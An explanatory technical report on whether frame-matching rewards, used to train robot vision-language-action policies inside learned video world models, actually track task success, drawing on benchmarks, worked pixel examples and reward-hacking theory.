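# Do frame-matching rewards track task success in robot reinforcement learning?

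## How robots are trained inside a learned simulator, and what a frame-matching reward measures

A robot policy is a neural network that chooses a robot's actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the next short sequence of arm and gripper movements, called an action chunk. Engineers usually train them first by imitation. People steer the robot through a task by remote control while the system logs the camera frames and the movements, and the network learns to reproduce the movements from the frames.

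A policy trained by imitation learns from logged data that mostly show the robot acting correctly. Once the policy makes a small error, the gripper is somewhere the data never covered, so the next prediction is slightly worse and the errors compound. Reinforcement learning addresses this problem by letting the policy act, scoring each attempt and making the better-scoring actions more likely. The policy therefore also learns from the situations its own mistakes produce.

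*VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes practice on real robots as prohibitively expensive and possibly unsafe, and *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a real scene can't simply be reset after a failed attempt. Hand-built physics simulators avoid physical damage, but they take a lot of work to build, training in them often needs millions of interactions, and the learned policy may not work as well on a real robot.

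A world model here is a network trained on robot data to predict future camera frames from current frames and actions. Given a picture of the table and a short sequence of movements, it generates a short video of what the camera would probably show. A policy can then practise inside the generated video. One run of a policy is called a rollout, whether in the real world, a physics simulator or a world model.

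Rollouts in a world model drift because the model predicts each new frame partly from its own earlier predictions. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning these errors compound along the trajectories the current policy chooses, so the simulator's quality depends on which policy is using it. Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a world model only on successful demonstrations. The model handled unfamiliar combinations of situation and action poorly, so they added to its training data rollouts from an imitation-trained policy with random noise in its actions.

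### Why generated video needs a substitute reward

A physics simulator stores the position of every object, so it can check success directly. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated robot tasks, defines each goal as a list of logical conditions such as On(A, B) or Open(X). The run ends when the simulator's internal state meets all of them.

Generated video has no record of the object positions that a simulator's success test uses. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot world models, notes that such a test can't be applied to generated frames without a validated way to reconstruct those positions. Training a policy in a world model therefore requires some other score. One option is a learned reward model, a network trained on robot trajectories to judge progress or success from frames. Another is to ask a general vision-language model whether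 the video shows the task completed. A frame-matching reward needs fewer resources than either. It treats the logged demonstration as the right answer and rewards the policy for producing video that looks like it.

### One training step

VLA-RFT, a robot policy trained to match logged frames, is an example of this loop. A step starts with one logged frame, the instruction, and the robot's joint positions at that moment. The log also contains the next *T* frames of the demonstration.

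From this start the policy samples *N* different action chunks. The sampling has to be random, since identical chunks would leave nothing to compare, so Li and colleagues add a small network that sets how much noise goes into the actions. For each chunk, the world model predicts a frame from the start frame and the first action, then predicts another from that frame and the second action, and so on to the end of the chunk. The policy therefore chooses the whole chunk from a single real frame, whereas in World-Env it receives each predicted frame and uses it to pick the next action.

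Each of the *N* predicted videos now gets a reward:

R = −Σₜ [ λ₁ · L1(x̂ₜ, xₜ) + λ₂ · LPIPS(x̂ₜ, xₜ) ]

Here x̂ₜ is the predicted frame at time *t*, xₜ is the logged frame at the same time, L1 and LPIPS measure how different two images are, and the λs are weights. A perfect match gives the highest possible reward, which is zero.

The last part of the step turns rewards into a change in the policy. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems. It scores each rollout against the average of its group:

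Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_N)

Aᵢ is the advantage. The update makes chunks with a positive advantage more likely and chunks with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy. The world model stays fixed, and the next step begins from another logged frame.

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of −0.10, −0.12, −0.18 and −0.20. The mean is −0.15, so the advantages are +0.05, +0.03, −0.03 and −0.05. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Jin and colleagues use, also divide by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.041, which gives roughly +1.2, +0.7, −0.7 and −1.2. Because this division removes the scale, four videos whose rewards differed by a hundredth as much would get the same advantages, even if the differences came only from flicker in the predicted images.

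Training on success itself also differs in that some groups of attempts give no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when the reward is simply right or wrong, and every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy does not change. With success probability *p* and group size *G*, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, so a policy that succeeds nine times in ten, sampled in groups of four, would get no signal from about 66% of its groups.

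A frame-matching reward rarely produces a tie. Xiao and colleagues count this as an advantage of graded rewards in general, because every group of rollouts then contributes to training. It also means that when all four rollouts fail, the policy still moves towards whichever failure looked most like the demonstration. That may be the near miss, which would be desirable, or the rollout in which the arm blocked less of the background.

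### What the image distances measure

L1 is the mean absolute difference between two images, pixel by pixel. For images with *n* pixel values,

L1(x̂, x) = (1/n) Σⱼ |x̂ⱼ − xⱼ|

L1 weights every pixel equally. Suppose a frame is 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a cube fills 20 by 20 of them. If the logged frame shows the cube in the gripper but the predicted frame shows it still on the table, two patches of 400 pixels are wrong. With a contrast of 0.5 against the background, that adds about 0.006 to L1, less than the 0.01 added by a brightness error of 0.01 across the whole frame. An error that the world model makes in all *N* rollouts largely cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean reward, but one that varies between rollouts remains and can mask the cube's effect on the reward.

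LPIPS measures how far apart two images are in the internal features of a neural network trained on ordinary photographs. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* because pixel differences match human perception badly. Blurring an image, for example, changes its appearance a lot but its pixel error only a little. They collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original, and showed that deep features matched people's judgements far better than older measures did. The patches were 64 pixels wide, and people were judging appearance. LPIPS is therefore a good measure of whether two pictures look alike, but it was not fitted to detect whether a robot is holding a cup.

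Papers on world models often report two older scores, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). PSNR expresses the mean squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to 20 dB and 0.001 to 30 dB. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. Higher PSNR and SSIM scores indicate a closer match, as do lower L1 and LPIPS scores.

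### Model accuracy, frame matching and goal images

The same distances are used for several purposes, so it is easy to mistake one kind of evidence for another. LPIPS, for example, appears in all three rows below.

| Quantity | Actions that go into the world model | What the predicted frames have to resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | The logged actions | The real frames that followed those actions |
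| Frame-matching reward | The policy's own sampled actions | The logged frames from the same start |
| Goal-image reward | The policy's own sampled actions | One picture of the finished task |

Li and colleagues test the accuracy of their world model by feeding it logged actions from LIBERO, and report an average PSNR of 25.23 dB, SSIM of 0.906 and LPIPS of 0.059. Any difference between the generated and real frames in that test comes from model error, because the logged actions are the ones that produced the real frames. The frame-matching reward uses the policy's actions instead, so the difference reflects both model error and how the policy's behavior departs from the logged behavior. One variant of the reward is meant to remove the effect of model error by running the logged actions through the world model too and comparing the two generated videos.

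A high accuracy score for the world model does not show that the reward is good. Even if a perfectly accurate model produced a video of the robot dropping the bowl, the reward might not rank that video below a clumsy success. A good reward formula also can't make up for a poor model, because the frames it scores may never happen in reality.

The goal-image reward ignores the route, so a policy that reaches the right final scene by an unusual path can receive the full reward. The frame-matching reward penalizes an unusual path at every frame, and likewise penalizes following the logged path at half speed, but it gives guidance long before the task is finished. The "similarity-based" reward that Jin and colleagues test uses LPIPS to compare frames with a picture of the goal, so their results with it apply to frame matching only by analogy. A related reward, the "reconstruction" reward in *WAM-RL*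 (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026), compares the frames a world model predicted with the frames the robot then produced. It rewards the policy for carrying out the model's plan and doesn't use a demonstration in the comparison.

Rewards for visual likeness are older than video world models. In *Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016) rewarded agents in simple games and a simulated robot face for resembling a goal picture, or a single image that summarised a whole movement. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, objected that using a target image assumes the end state will look similar and doesn't show the learner which parts of the picture matter, so a shadow on a door may count for more than whether the door is open.

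### The two simulated benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these rewards comes from simulated tasks, because researchers can test for success there after training. They can train a policy inside a world model on whatever reward is available, then run it in the physics simulator and count how often it completes the task.

LIBERO has 130 tasks for a single arm, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Three of its suites have ten tasks each and vary one thing at a time: where the objects are (Spatial), which object to move (Object) or what to do with the objects (Goal). The other 100 tasks combine these variations, and the ten longest form the Long suite. Papers on VLA policies usually report success rates on these four suites.

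*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks with 731 objects and five types of robot. Its demonstrations come from programs that a language model writes and then corrects based on how they run in simulation. The simulator can also vary clutter, background, lighting, table height and the wording of the instruction. This variation matters for any reward based on pixels, but Jin and colleagues switch it off when they evaluate their trained policies. Neither benchmark shows how policies perform on a physical robot, where people have to watch and judge whether the task succeeded.

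### The question

GRPO uses only the reward differences between rollouts that share a start. A correlation between reward and success pooled over many tasks can therefore be misleading. Easy starts may produce both close frame matches and frequent successes, even if the reward ranks rollouts from the same start no better than chance. The relevant test is to take two rollouts from the same start with different frame-matching rewards and execute both sets of actions in a physics simulator or on a real robot to see which succeeds. If the reward covers only a short chunk, the policy has to continue to the end of the task before success can be measured.

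A reward that passes that test before training may fail it afterwards, because training changes the rollouts. The policy moves towards actions that score well, which might include actions for which the world model had little data. It may then exploit errors in the model or the reward, scoring higher without doing the real task any better. The question is therefore whether, among rollouts from the same start, those with higher rewards succeed more often, and whether this still holds for rollouts from a policy that has trained on the reward.

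## When matching logged frames implies success, and when it does not

In the most favorable case, a frame-matching reward does identify success. Suppose that:

1. the logged demonstration completed the task;
2. the rollout starts from the same physical state as the demonstration, and both run to the end of the task;
3. the world model is accurate, so its predicted frames are the ones a camera would record if the robot carried out the policy's actions;
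4. the frames show everything that success depends on, so two runs with identical frames have the same outcome.

If the reward is zero, its highest value, every predicted frame equals the corresponding logged frame. By condition 3, the real frames would equal the logged frames too. By condition 2, these frames include the outcome, so by condition 4 the real run ends as the demonstration did. By condition 1, that ending is a success.

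The argument covers only exact matches, which don't occur in practice. Even when a learned model is given the logged actions, it doesn't reproduce the logged frames exactly. When Li and colleagues tested the accuracy of VLA-RFT's world model, the typical pixel error was about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO therefore ranks only imperfect matches, and the argument doesn't apply to those rankings. It also doesn't imply that a successful rollout has to match the log.

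Training on short chunks also weakens condition 2. The start is the same, but the frames usually stop before the task is finished. An exact match then shows that the robot has got as far as the demonstrator had, and the policy still has to finish the task.

Matching can nevertheless work very well when the conditions nearly hold. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested a planner on Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The planner tried out action sequences in an exact copy of the simulator and kept those whose last frame was closest to a target image, as measured in the features of a pretrained network. It solved none of 72 episodes across six object tasks when the target was a picture of the finished task, but 65 when the target was the frame 20 steps ahead in that episode's own demonstration. In the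 second case, it solved half of the Push episodes and 59 of the 60 in the other five tasks. The paper's explanation is that reproducing the recorded arm pose also moves the object as recorded. The simulation was exact and the target was always close by, conditions much more favorable than a policy trained in generated video can count on.

### Near matches

A harmless difference in the arm's position can affect the L1 distance more than the few pixels that show whether the task succeeded. For example, Rollout A completes the task by a different route from the log. In one 224 by 224 frame (50,176 pixels), the arm is therefore in a different place, and 3% of the pixels differ by 0.4. The L1 distance is 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012.

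Rollout B copies the logged arm movement exactly but misses the object, which is 12 by 12 pixels. The object is missing from its logged position and appears where the logged frame has bare table. Each pixel in these two 144-pixel patches differs by 0.5, so the distance is 288 × 0.5 / 50,176, or about 0.0029.

With L1 alone as the reward, A earns −0.012 and B about −0.0029. In a group of two, the advantages are about −0.0046 for A and +0.0046 for B, so the update makes the failure (B) more likely and the success (A) less likely. These advantages are small, but versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation would scale them to −1 and +1. A successful rollout earns less than B if it changes more than 360 pixels by 0.4, which is a patch of about 19 by 19 pixels, or 0.7% of the frame.

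Adding LPIPS might change this ranking. A missing object and a misplaced arm both alter local shapes, which a feature network responds to, so the result would depend on the images and on the weights of the two terms.

Measurements with other feature networks suggest that they reduce the bias towards the arm but don't remove it. In nine Meta-World object tasks, Sakib and colleagues moved either the robot's hand 5 cm out of place or the object just far enough off target to count as a failure, keeping the other in the right place. In raw pixels, the hand error changed the image 6.3 to 35 times as much as the object error. In the features of the pretrained networks DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2, the ratio was roughly 2 to 14. In CLIP's features, the two errors had equal effects on one task, and the hand error had the larger effect on the other eight. The study did not test LPIPS.

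The same study found that the DINOv2 features contain the object's position. A simple linear readout located the object to within 0.14 to 0.77 times the distance that separates success from failure. The feature distance loses this information when it adds up differences over the whole image, because most of them come from the robot.

Researchers have known about this problem for some time. *ROLL* (2020), a method for learning from goal images, isolates the object before comparing images because the arm would otherwise distort the reward. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) trains its model to reconstruct only task-relevant regions, and its gains are clearest on tasks with small objects. In the example above, comparing only the 288 decisive pixels would give B an error of 0.5 and A almost none, so A, the success, would score better.

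Masking has drawbacks too. *ROLL* reports that simple masking performs poorly when something hides the object, and a gripper often hides it during a grasp. An object-only comparison also can't distinguish between rollouts until one of them moves the object, so it loses the guidance from arm position that worked so well for the Meta-World planner.

### Other successful routes

A log shows only one way to continue from any given frame. If the demonstrator moved the cup around the left side of a bowl, the reward is higher for going left, even though going right may be just as good.

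Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) argue in *NORA-1.5* that when several paths are valid, a reward based on the distance between a policy's actions and the logged actions can bias the policy towards the demonstrated path and discourage it from exploring others. Their own training combined an action-distance reward with a goal-based reward from a world model and gave the action term half the weight. The objection also applies to frame matching, since a different path produces different frames throughout.

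When every rollout in a group succeeds, a success reward would leave the policy unchanged, but a frame-matching reward still scores the rollouts differently because it measures resemblance to the logged frames. Suppose four successful rollouts have L1 distances of 0.002, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.014. The mean is 0.008, so the advantages are +0.006, +0.004, −0.004 and −0.006, and the update makes the last two rollouts less likely even though they succeeded. A policy that already succeeds most of the time would get many such updates.

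When every rollout fails, the same property can be useful because it may favor rollouts that nearly succeed. But because of the pixel counts above, a rollout that copies the arm's logged motion and never touches the object can still outscore one that moved the object most of the way by another path.

The best evidence on how much it matters if a policy learns only one route comes from training on task success itself. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two VLA policies, π₀ and π₀.₅, in physics simulators that reported whether each rollout succeeded. During ordinary reinforcement learning on one benchmark, the rollouts as a whole became more alike, but the successful ones became more varied. Over the same period, π₀'s success rate rose from 41% to 75%.

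Their method, DRIVE, rewards this variety directly. It collects a group of rollouts with the same task and starting conditions, turns each into a sequence of image features, and compares the sequences with a measure that largely ignores differences in speed. A rollout's diversity is one minus its average similarity to the rest of the group. Only successful rollouts earn a bonus, which rises with their diversity. Frame matching does nearly the opposite, giving the most reward to whichever success looks most like one particular run.

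The researchers then tested the policies under conditions that differed from training. Across three simulated benchmarks, DRIVE raised average success from 48.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 53.4% for π₀, and from 71.1% to 73.1% for π₀.₅. On a real two-armed robot, DRIVE raised success from 64% to 75% in tests with distracting objects or a changed background or lighting. They ran 50 trials for each task and condition. In simulation, giving every success the same bonus or shuffling the bonuses at random among the successes worked less well than DRIVE, so the gain seems to come from variety itself rather than from extra reward for success.

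Some of the margins are small. For π₀.₅, loosening the cap on each update reached 72.6% without a diversity bonus. Both real tasks, clicking a bell and pressing a stapler, were also simple. Li, Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy on frame matching, so their results don't show how much it would lower success. They do make it likely that success would fall mainly in unfamiliar conditions, where a policy with several routes can try another if one fails.

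### Different timing

Frame matching also penalizes correct movements made at the wrong time, and even a short delay can add a large penalty. Suppose the gripper appears as a block 40 pixels high that differs from the background by 0.4 and moves sideways by 10 pixels per frame. A rollout that makes every movement correctly but one frame late differs from the log in two 400-pixel strips per frame. Its L1 distance is about 0.0064 per frame, more than twice the penalty rollout B received for missing the object.

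Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, measured how a mistimed demonstration affects training. They trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks using one video per task, with the first fifth at its original speed and the rest sped up five to ten times. The score was the time an agent spent in the completed state, as a fraction of the expert's. Agents averaged 0.11 when rewarded for matching frames within a fixed window around the same moment, and 0.50 when rewarded for covering the video's frames in the right order at any pace.

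The fixed-window reward taught agents to spend equal time on each frame of the video. When opening a door, for example, the agent moved very slowly through the part that was sped up in the video and ran out of time. The same reward worked well with undistorted videos. Short chunks logged on the same robot should have much smaller timing errors than the distorted ones, so the size of the performance drop probably doesn't apply to a policy like VLA-RFT.

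Relaxing the timing can create new problems. Huey and colleagues show that if any rollout frame may match any logged frame, a rollout that goes through the stages in reverse can earn as much reward as the correct one. If matches must move forward through the log but may stay on the same frame, an agent that stalls halfway can earn as much as one that finishes. Their reward avoids both problems by requiring the agent to cover every stage in order. It still relies on image distances, and when its agents failed, they tended to follow the general motion but miss details such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect that the distance gives more weight to the arm than to such details, the same bias that put rollout B ahead.

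### Hidden contact and grip force

Condition 4 fails when success depends on something the camera can't see. A gripper that squeezes a rigid cup harder stops at the same width, so a firm grip and a weak one can look the same on camera. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), which adds touch sensing to a world model, gives a similar example in which a robot hand around a cup may look the same from a distance whether it is not touching the cup, touching it lightly or holding it firmly. *HiTac-WAM* (2026), another model with touch sensing, addresses rewards directly. A score based on appearance can confuse a successful grasp with a failure that looks like it, because pressure and the beginning of a slip may show up only weakly or late in camera images.

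In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tested how much of this information visual models capture by training a small readout to recover measured forces from the features of frozen image, video, world and policy models. Most of the models captured when contact occurred but not how much force it involved, and further training on robot data didn't improve this. The success with contact timing may not carry over to frame-matching rewards, because a readout trained to find contact can succeed even where a plain image distance gives contact almost no weight.

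Hidden force matters most when the scored frames end early. If they continue until the cup is on the shelf, an accurate model would show the cup dropping when the grip is too weak. If they end just after the fingers close, a weak grip and a firm one earn the same reward. A longer video only helps if the model can predict the drop, and a model that works from frames lacks the same force information as the reward. Unless the action it receives specifies the grip force, the model has little information for predicting a drop, and if it learned mostly from successful grasps, it will probably show the cup staying in the hand.

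### Flawed logs

If someone marked a failed attempt in the log as a success, a perfect match reproduces the failure. Much more often the demonstration did succeed, but with hesitations, detours or an accidental nudge along the way, and frame matching rewards the policy for copying these too. In one of the videos that Huey and colleagues use, the robot pauses for a long time before picking up a stick to push a bottle. A policy that skips the pause does the task better, but its frames are out of step with the log from then on. Li and colleagues acknowledge in VLA-RFT that the quality of the expert data limits the policy and makes it harder to find strategies that surpass the expert's.

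Every rollout also has to start from a logged frame, because the reward needs a logged continuation. Once the policy has knocked the cup over, a log of successes normally contains nothing to compare the next frames with. Hung and colleagues say that action-distance rewards give no guidance once a policy has left the demonstrated path, and the same is true of frame-matching rewards. This removes part of the reason for using reinforcement learning, because the policy can learn from its own mistakes only until the end of the chunk in which it makes them.

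### Logged frames or replayed actions as the reference

So far the reference has been the real logged frames. The alternative is to run the logged actions through the same world model and compare the policy's generated video with that replay. A world model that generates one number instead of an image shows the difference.

Let the action *a* be how far the gripper moves. In reality the gripper ends up at *a*, but the model predicts *a* + 0.2. The logged action was 1, so the log shows the gripper at 1, while the replay shows it at 1.2. The two rewards are:

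Logged frames: R(a) = −|(a + 0.2) − 1| = −|a − 0.8|

Replayed actions: R(a) = −|(a + 0.2) − 1.2| = −|a − 1|

With logged frames as the reference, the best action is 0.8, and the real gripper stops 0.2 short because the policy has learned to correct an error that exists only in the model. With the replay as the reference, the error appears in both sets of frames being compared and cancels, so the best action is 1. Li and colleagues tested both references in VLA-RFT, and the replay gave the larger gain in task success.

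The model's error cancels completely only when it is the same for every action. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the replay guarantees that the logged action gets the top score, but not that the other actions are ranked correctly. Suppose the model adds 0.2 to an action of 0.9 but 0.45 to an action of 0.7. It predicts 1.1 and 1.15, and the replay is at 1.2, so 0.7 earns more than 0.9 even though it is further from the logged action in reality. This matters for GRPO because it ranks sampled actions, which will rarely include the logged one exactly.

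Neither reference helps if the model shows a missed grasp as a successful one. Suppose the policy closes the gripper 2 cm to one side of a cup and lifts, and the model shows the cup rising. The cup also rises in the log and in the replay, so the model's frames differ from either reference only in the slightly displaced arm. The failed grasp therefore gets almost as much reward as a perfect one.

Models trained on successful demonstrations are prone to this error. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same case, in which a model trained on few failures may predict success when the gripper closes beside the object. *VLAW* (2026) lists over-optimism, caused by mostly successful training data, as one of two major obstacles to useful world models. *WMPO* (2025) reports the same imbalance in Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot data. *VLAW* and *WMPO*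 both respond by running the policy on the task and fine-tuning the world model on the results, including failures.

The error may be hard to spot in the video. Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstruction or Semantics?* that a model can render plausible frames while missing the dynamics that matter for control. Contact seems especially hard to predict. In the Meta-World study, the planner solved 68% of object episodes when it used a learned progress score with exact simulation. When Sakib and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned predictor, success fell almost to zero because the predictions didn't capture fine contact.

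Training a world model on failures doesn't by itself fix the reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained one on both successful and failed runs, then tested how well several rewards told the two apart. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Similarity to a goal and plain prediction error scored between 0.47 and 0.50. A learned distance scored 0.85. It also compared predictions with a successful demonstration, but it had learned which moments and features to weight from closely matched pairs of successes and failures. These rewards compare network features rather than pixels, so the figures are only indirect evidence about L1 and LPIPS. They suggest that similarity to a successful run can be informative if the distance gives enough weight to the differences that decide the outcome.

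## What theory says about optimising an imperfect reward in an imperfect simulator

The pixel counts for rollouts A and B showed that a failed attempt can earn more reward than a successful one. Reinforcement learning theory covers the same kind of reversal between policies, which are compared by their average scores over many attempts. In this literature, the training reward is a proxy, or stand-in, for a true reward that is harder to measure. Here the proxy is frame matching and the true reward is task success.

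### Two kinds of reversal

A policy's value, J(π), is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, apply the same definition to simulators. The reward stays the same, but J₁ is now the value in reality and J₂ the value in the world model. If the two disagree about which of two policies is better, the model is exploitable. Some invented numbers show what this means:

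| | Success in reality | Success in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Policy B | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The model's error is 0.05 for policy A but 0.55 for policy B. Anyone who used the model to choose between them would pick B, which would reduce real success from 80% to 30%.

"Hackable" and "exploitable" describe what could happen. "Exploitation" usually means that a policy has actually benefited from the model's errors, as in *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models.

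### Large sets of policies always contain a reversal

A proxy is safe if it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or equivalent, meaning it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other proxy is safe on any set that contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly (an open set). This result covers the set of all policies and also the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, so considering only high-scoring policies doesn't make any other proxy safe.

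The proof is short for policies that can make a random choice at the start of an attempt and stick to it. If frame matching and success never disagreed about which of two policies is better, one policy would be best on both measures and another would be worst on both. Suppose a third policy is 60% of the way from worst to best on success and 70% of the way on frame matching. A policy that randomly picks the best policy with 65% probability before each attempt, and the worst otherwise, is 65% of the way up on both measures. It therefore beats the third policy on success but loses to it on frame matching. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy is equally far up both scales, which would make the two rewards equivalent. The proof is harder for policies that act only on the current state, but the conclusion is the same.

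Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved the matching result for world models. On any policy set containing an open set, a model is exploitable unless it is trivial or equivalent to reality. They needed a different proof because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards but depends nonlinearly on the model's transition probabilities. At each policy, changing the action probabilities in some direction raises the value fastest. If that direction differs between reality and the model, another small change raises the value in one and lowers it in the other, so they rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree everywhere, the model and reality rank all the policies the same way.

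The theorem covers any two value functions, so it also applies when both the reward and the simulator are wrong, such as when a policy is trained on frame matching in a world model but the goal is success in reality. But it assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to continuous arm movements. A neural network also can't adjust its behavior in each state independently, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set.

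### Finite sets of policies

The results are more favourable for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward in this case has a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One reward may tie two policies that the other ranks, but the two rewards never put a pair of policies in opposite orders. Bhamidipaty and colleagues later added a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. These counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state.

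Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because a plan that scores higher on it always cleans at least as many rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much.

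The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but it gives no reason to think frame matching is one. Also, no one knows in advance which policies a training run will pass through.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the guarantee doesn't carry over to world models, using a task with two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns the full reward in only one. Each attempt is equally likely to start in either state, so the third policy always ranks between the other two, whatever the model predicts about moving between states. Every possible model therefore ranks the three policies correctly, so there is no safe but non-equivalent model. The paper describes exploitation as persisting in finite policy sets, but it can't happen in this example. It remains an open question whether some other condition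 would guarantee a safe, non-equivalent model on finite sets.

### Exploitation implies hacking, but not the reverse

Any reversal caused by a faulty model could also come from a faulty reward. In the table, policy A is better in reality and policy B is better in the model. Suppose a new reward, used in the real world, equals how often B takes each action in each state minus how often A does. B's total under this reward exceeds A's by the sum of the squared differences in their visit counts. The true reward still favors A, so the two rewards are hackable. The new reward reproduces the model's mistake only for this pair of policies, and may rank others differently from the model.

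The converse fails because some rewards don't depend on what happens next. Suppose a robot gets the true reward for pressing the left button and the proxy reward for pressing the right one. The true reward then ranks a policy that always presses left above one that always presses right, and the proxy reverses that ranking. No error in a world model could cause the reversal, since the model only predicts the consequences of a press and the true reward doesn't depend on them. A perfect world model therefore rules out exploitation but not hacking.

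### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define ε-exploitation, in which one policy scores more than ε higher than another in reality but more than ε lower in the model. They derive how long the planning horizon can be before this becomes possible.

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its size. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. The model's error, δ, is the total variation distance between its predictions and reality: the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any set of next states, taken at the worst state and action. There is no ε-exploitation as long as the effective horizon is at most

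H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. With a stricter tolerance of ε = 0.1, it gives about 3.7 steps.

If policy A outperforms policy B by more than ε in reality, but B outperforms A by more than ε in the model, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. With an 11-step horizon and δ = 0.01, the error on each policy is at most 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, so the two errors add up to at most 2.

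The worst case can occur, for example when one grip always holds a cup, another has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step, and the model swaps the two. If holding the cup earns 1 per step, the first grip is really worth 11 and the second 10, but the model reverses these values. Most errors do less damage. In two small exploitable examples with a horizon of 10, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem ruled out only those above 8.79 and 8.52.

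The formula is hard to apply to video. If the model and reality are both deterministic and their next frames differ in a single pixel, δ is already 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε, barely more than one step. A useful δ would have to measure errors in physical facts, such as whether the cup is in the gripper, and cover the worst case. The average PSNR reported for VLA-RFT's world model does neither. The theorem still supports training on short chunks, although a short chunk may end before the outcome is visible.

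### Why a correlation measured before training is not enough

Running the starting policy many times can show whether frame matching correlates with success, but even a real correlation overstates what training will gain. Suppose the proxy and the true value are jointly normal with correlation 0.5, and the best of 16 rollouts is chosen by proxy score. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws as approximately (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 1.77 standard deviations for 16 draws. Each standard deviation of proxy score brings half a standard deviation of true value on average, so the expected true gain is about 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 if the rollout were chosen by true value.

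In this case, more selection keeps raising the average true value, but only half as fast as the reward. The correlation between the two weakens among the top scorers, to about 0.22 in the top sixteenth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that for jointly normal variables the correlation tends to zero as the cutoff rises, even while the average true value keeps growing. A low correlation after training therefore does not prove that the reward has failed.

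*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true value plus an error, and studies heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values more often than normally distributed ones. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough, a very high score almost always reflects a huge error, and outcomes selected for high scores are on average no better than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes this useless kind of over-optimisation from a harmful kind. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case in which the largest errors occur with the lowest true values, so selecting for high scores drives the true value to its minimum.

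A frame-matching reward can't rise above zero, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. Bounded rewards can still fail in a similar way. In another invented example, 60% of rollouts succeed and earn −0.03, and 38% visibly fail and earn −0.09. In the other 2%, the gripper misses but the model shows the cup rising exactly as in the log, which earns −0.01. The correlation between reward and success is 0.93, yet choosing the top scorer from a larger sample eventually makes things much worse:

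| Rollouts sampled | Chance that the top scorer really succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 16 | 72% |
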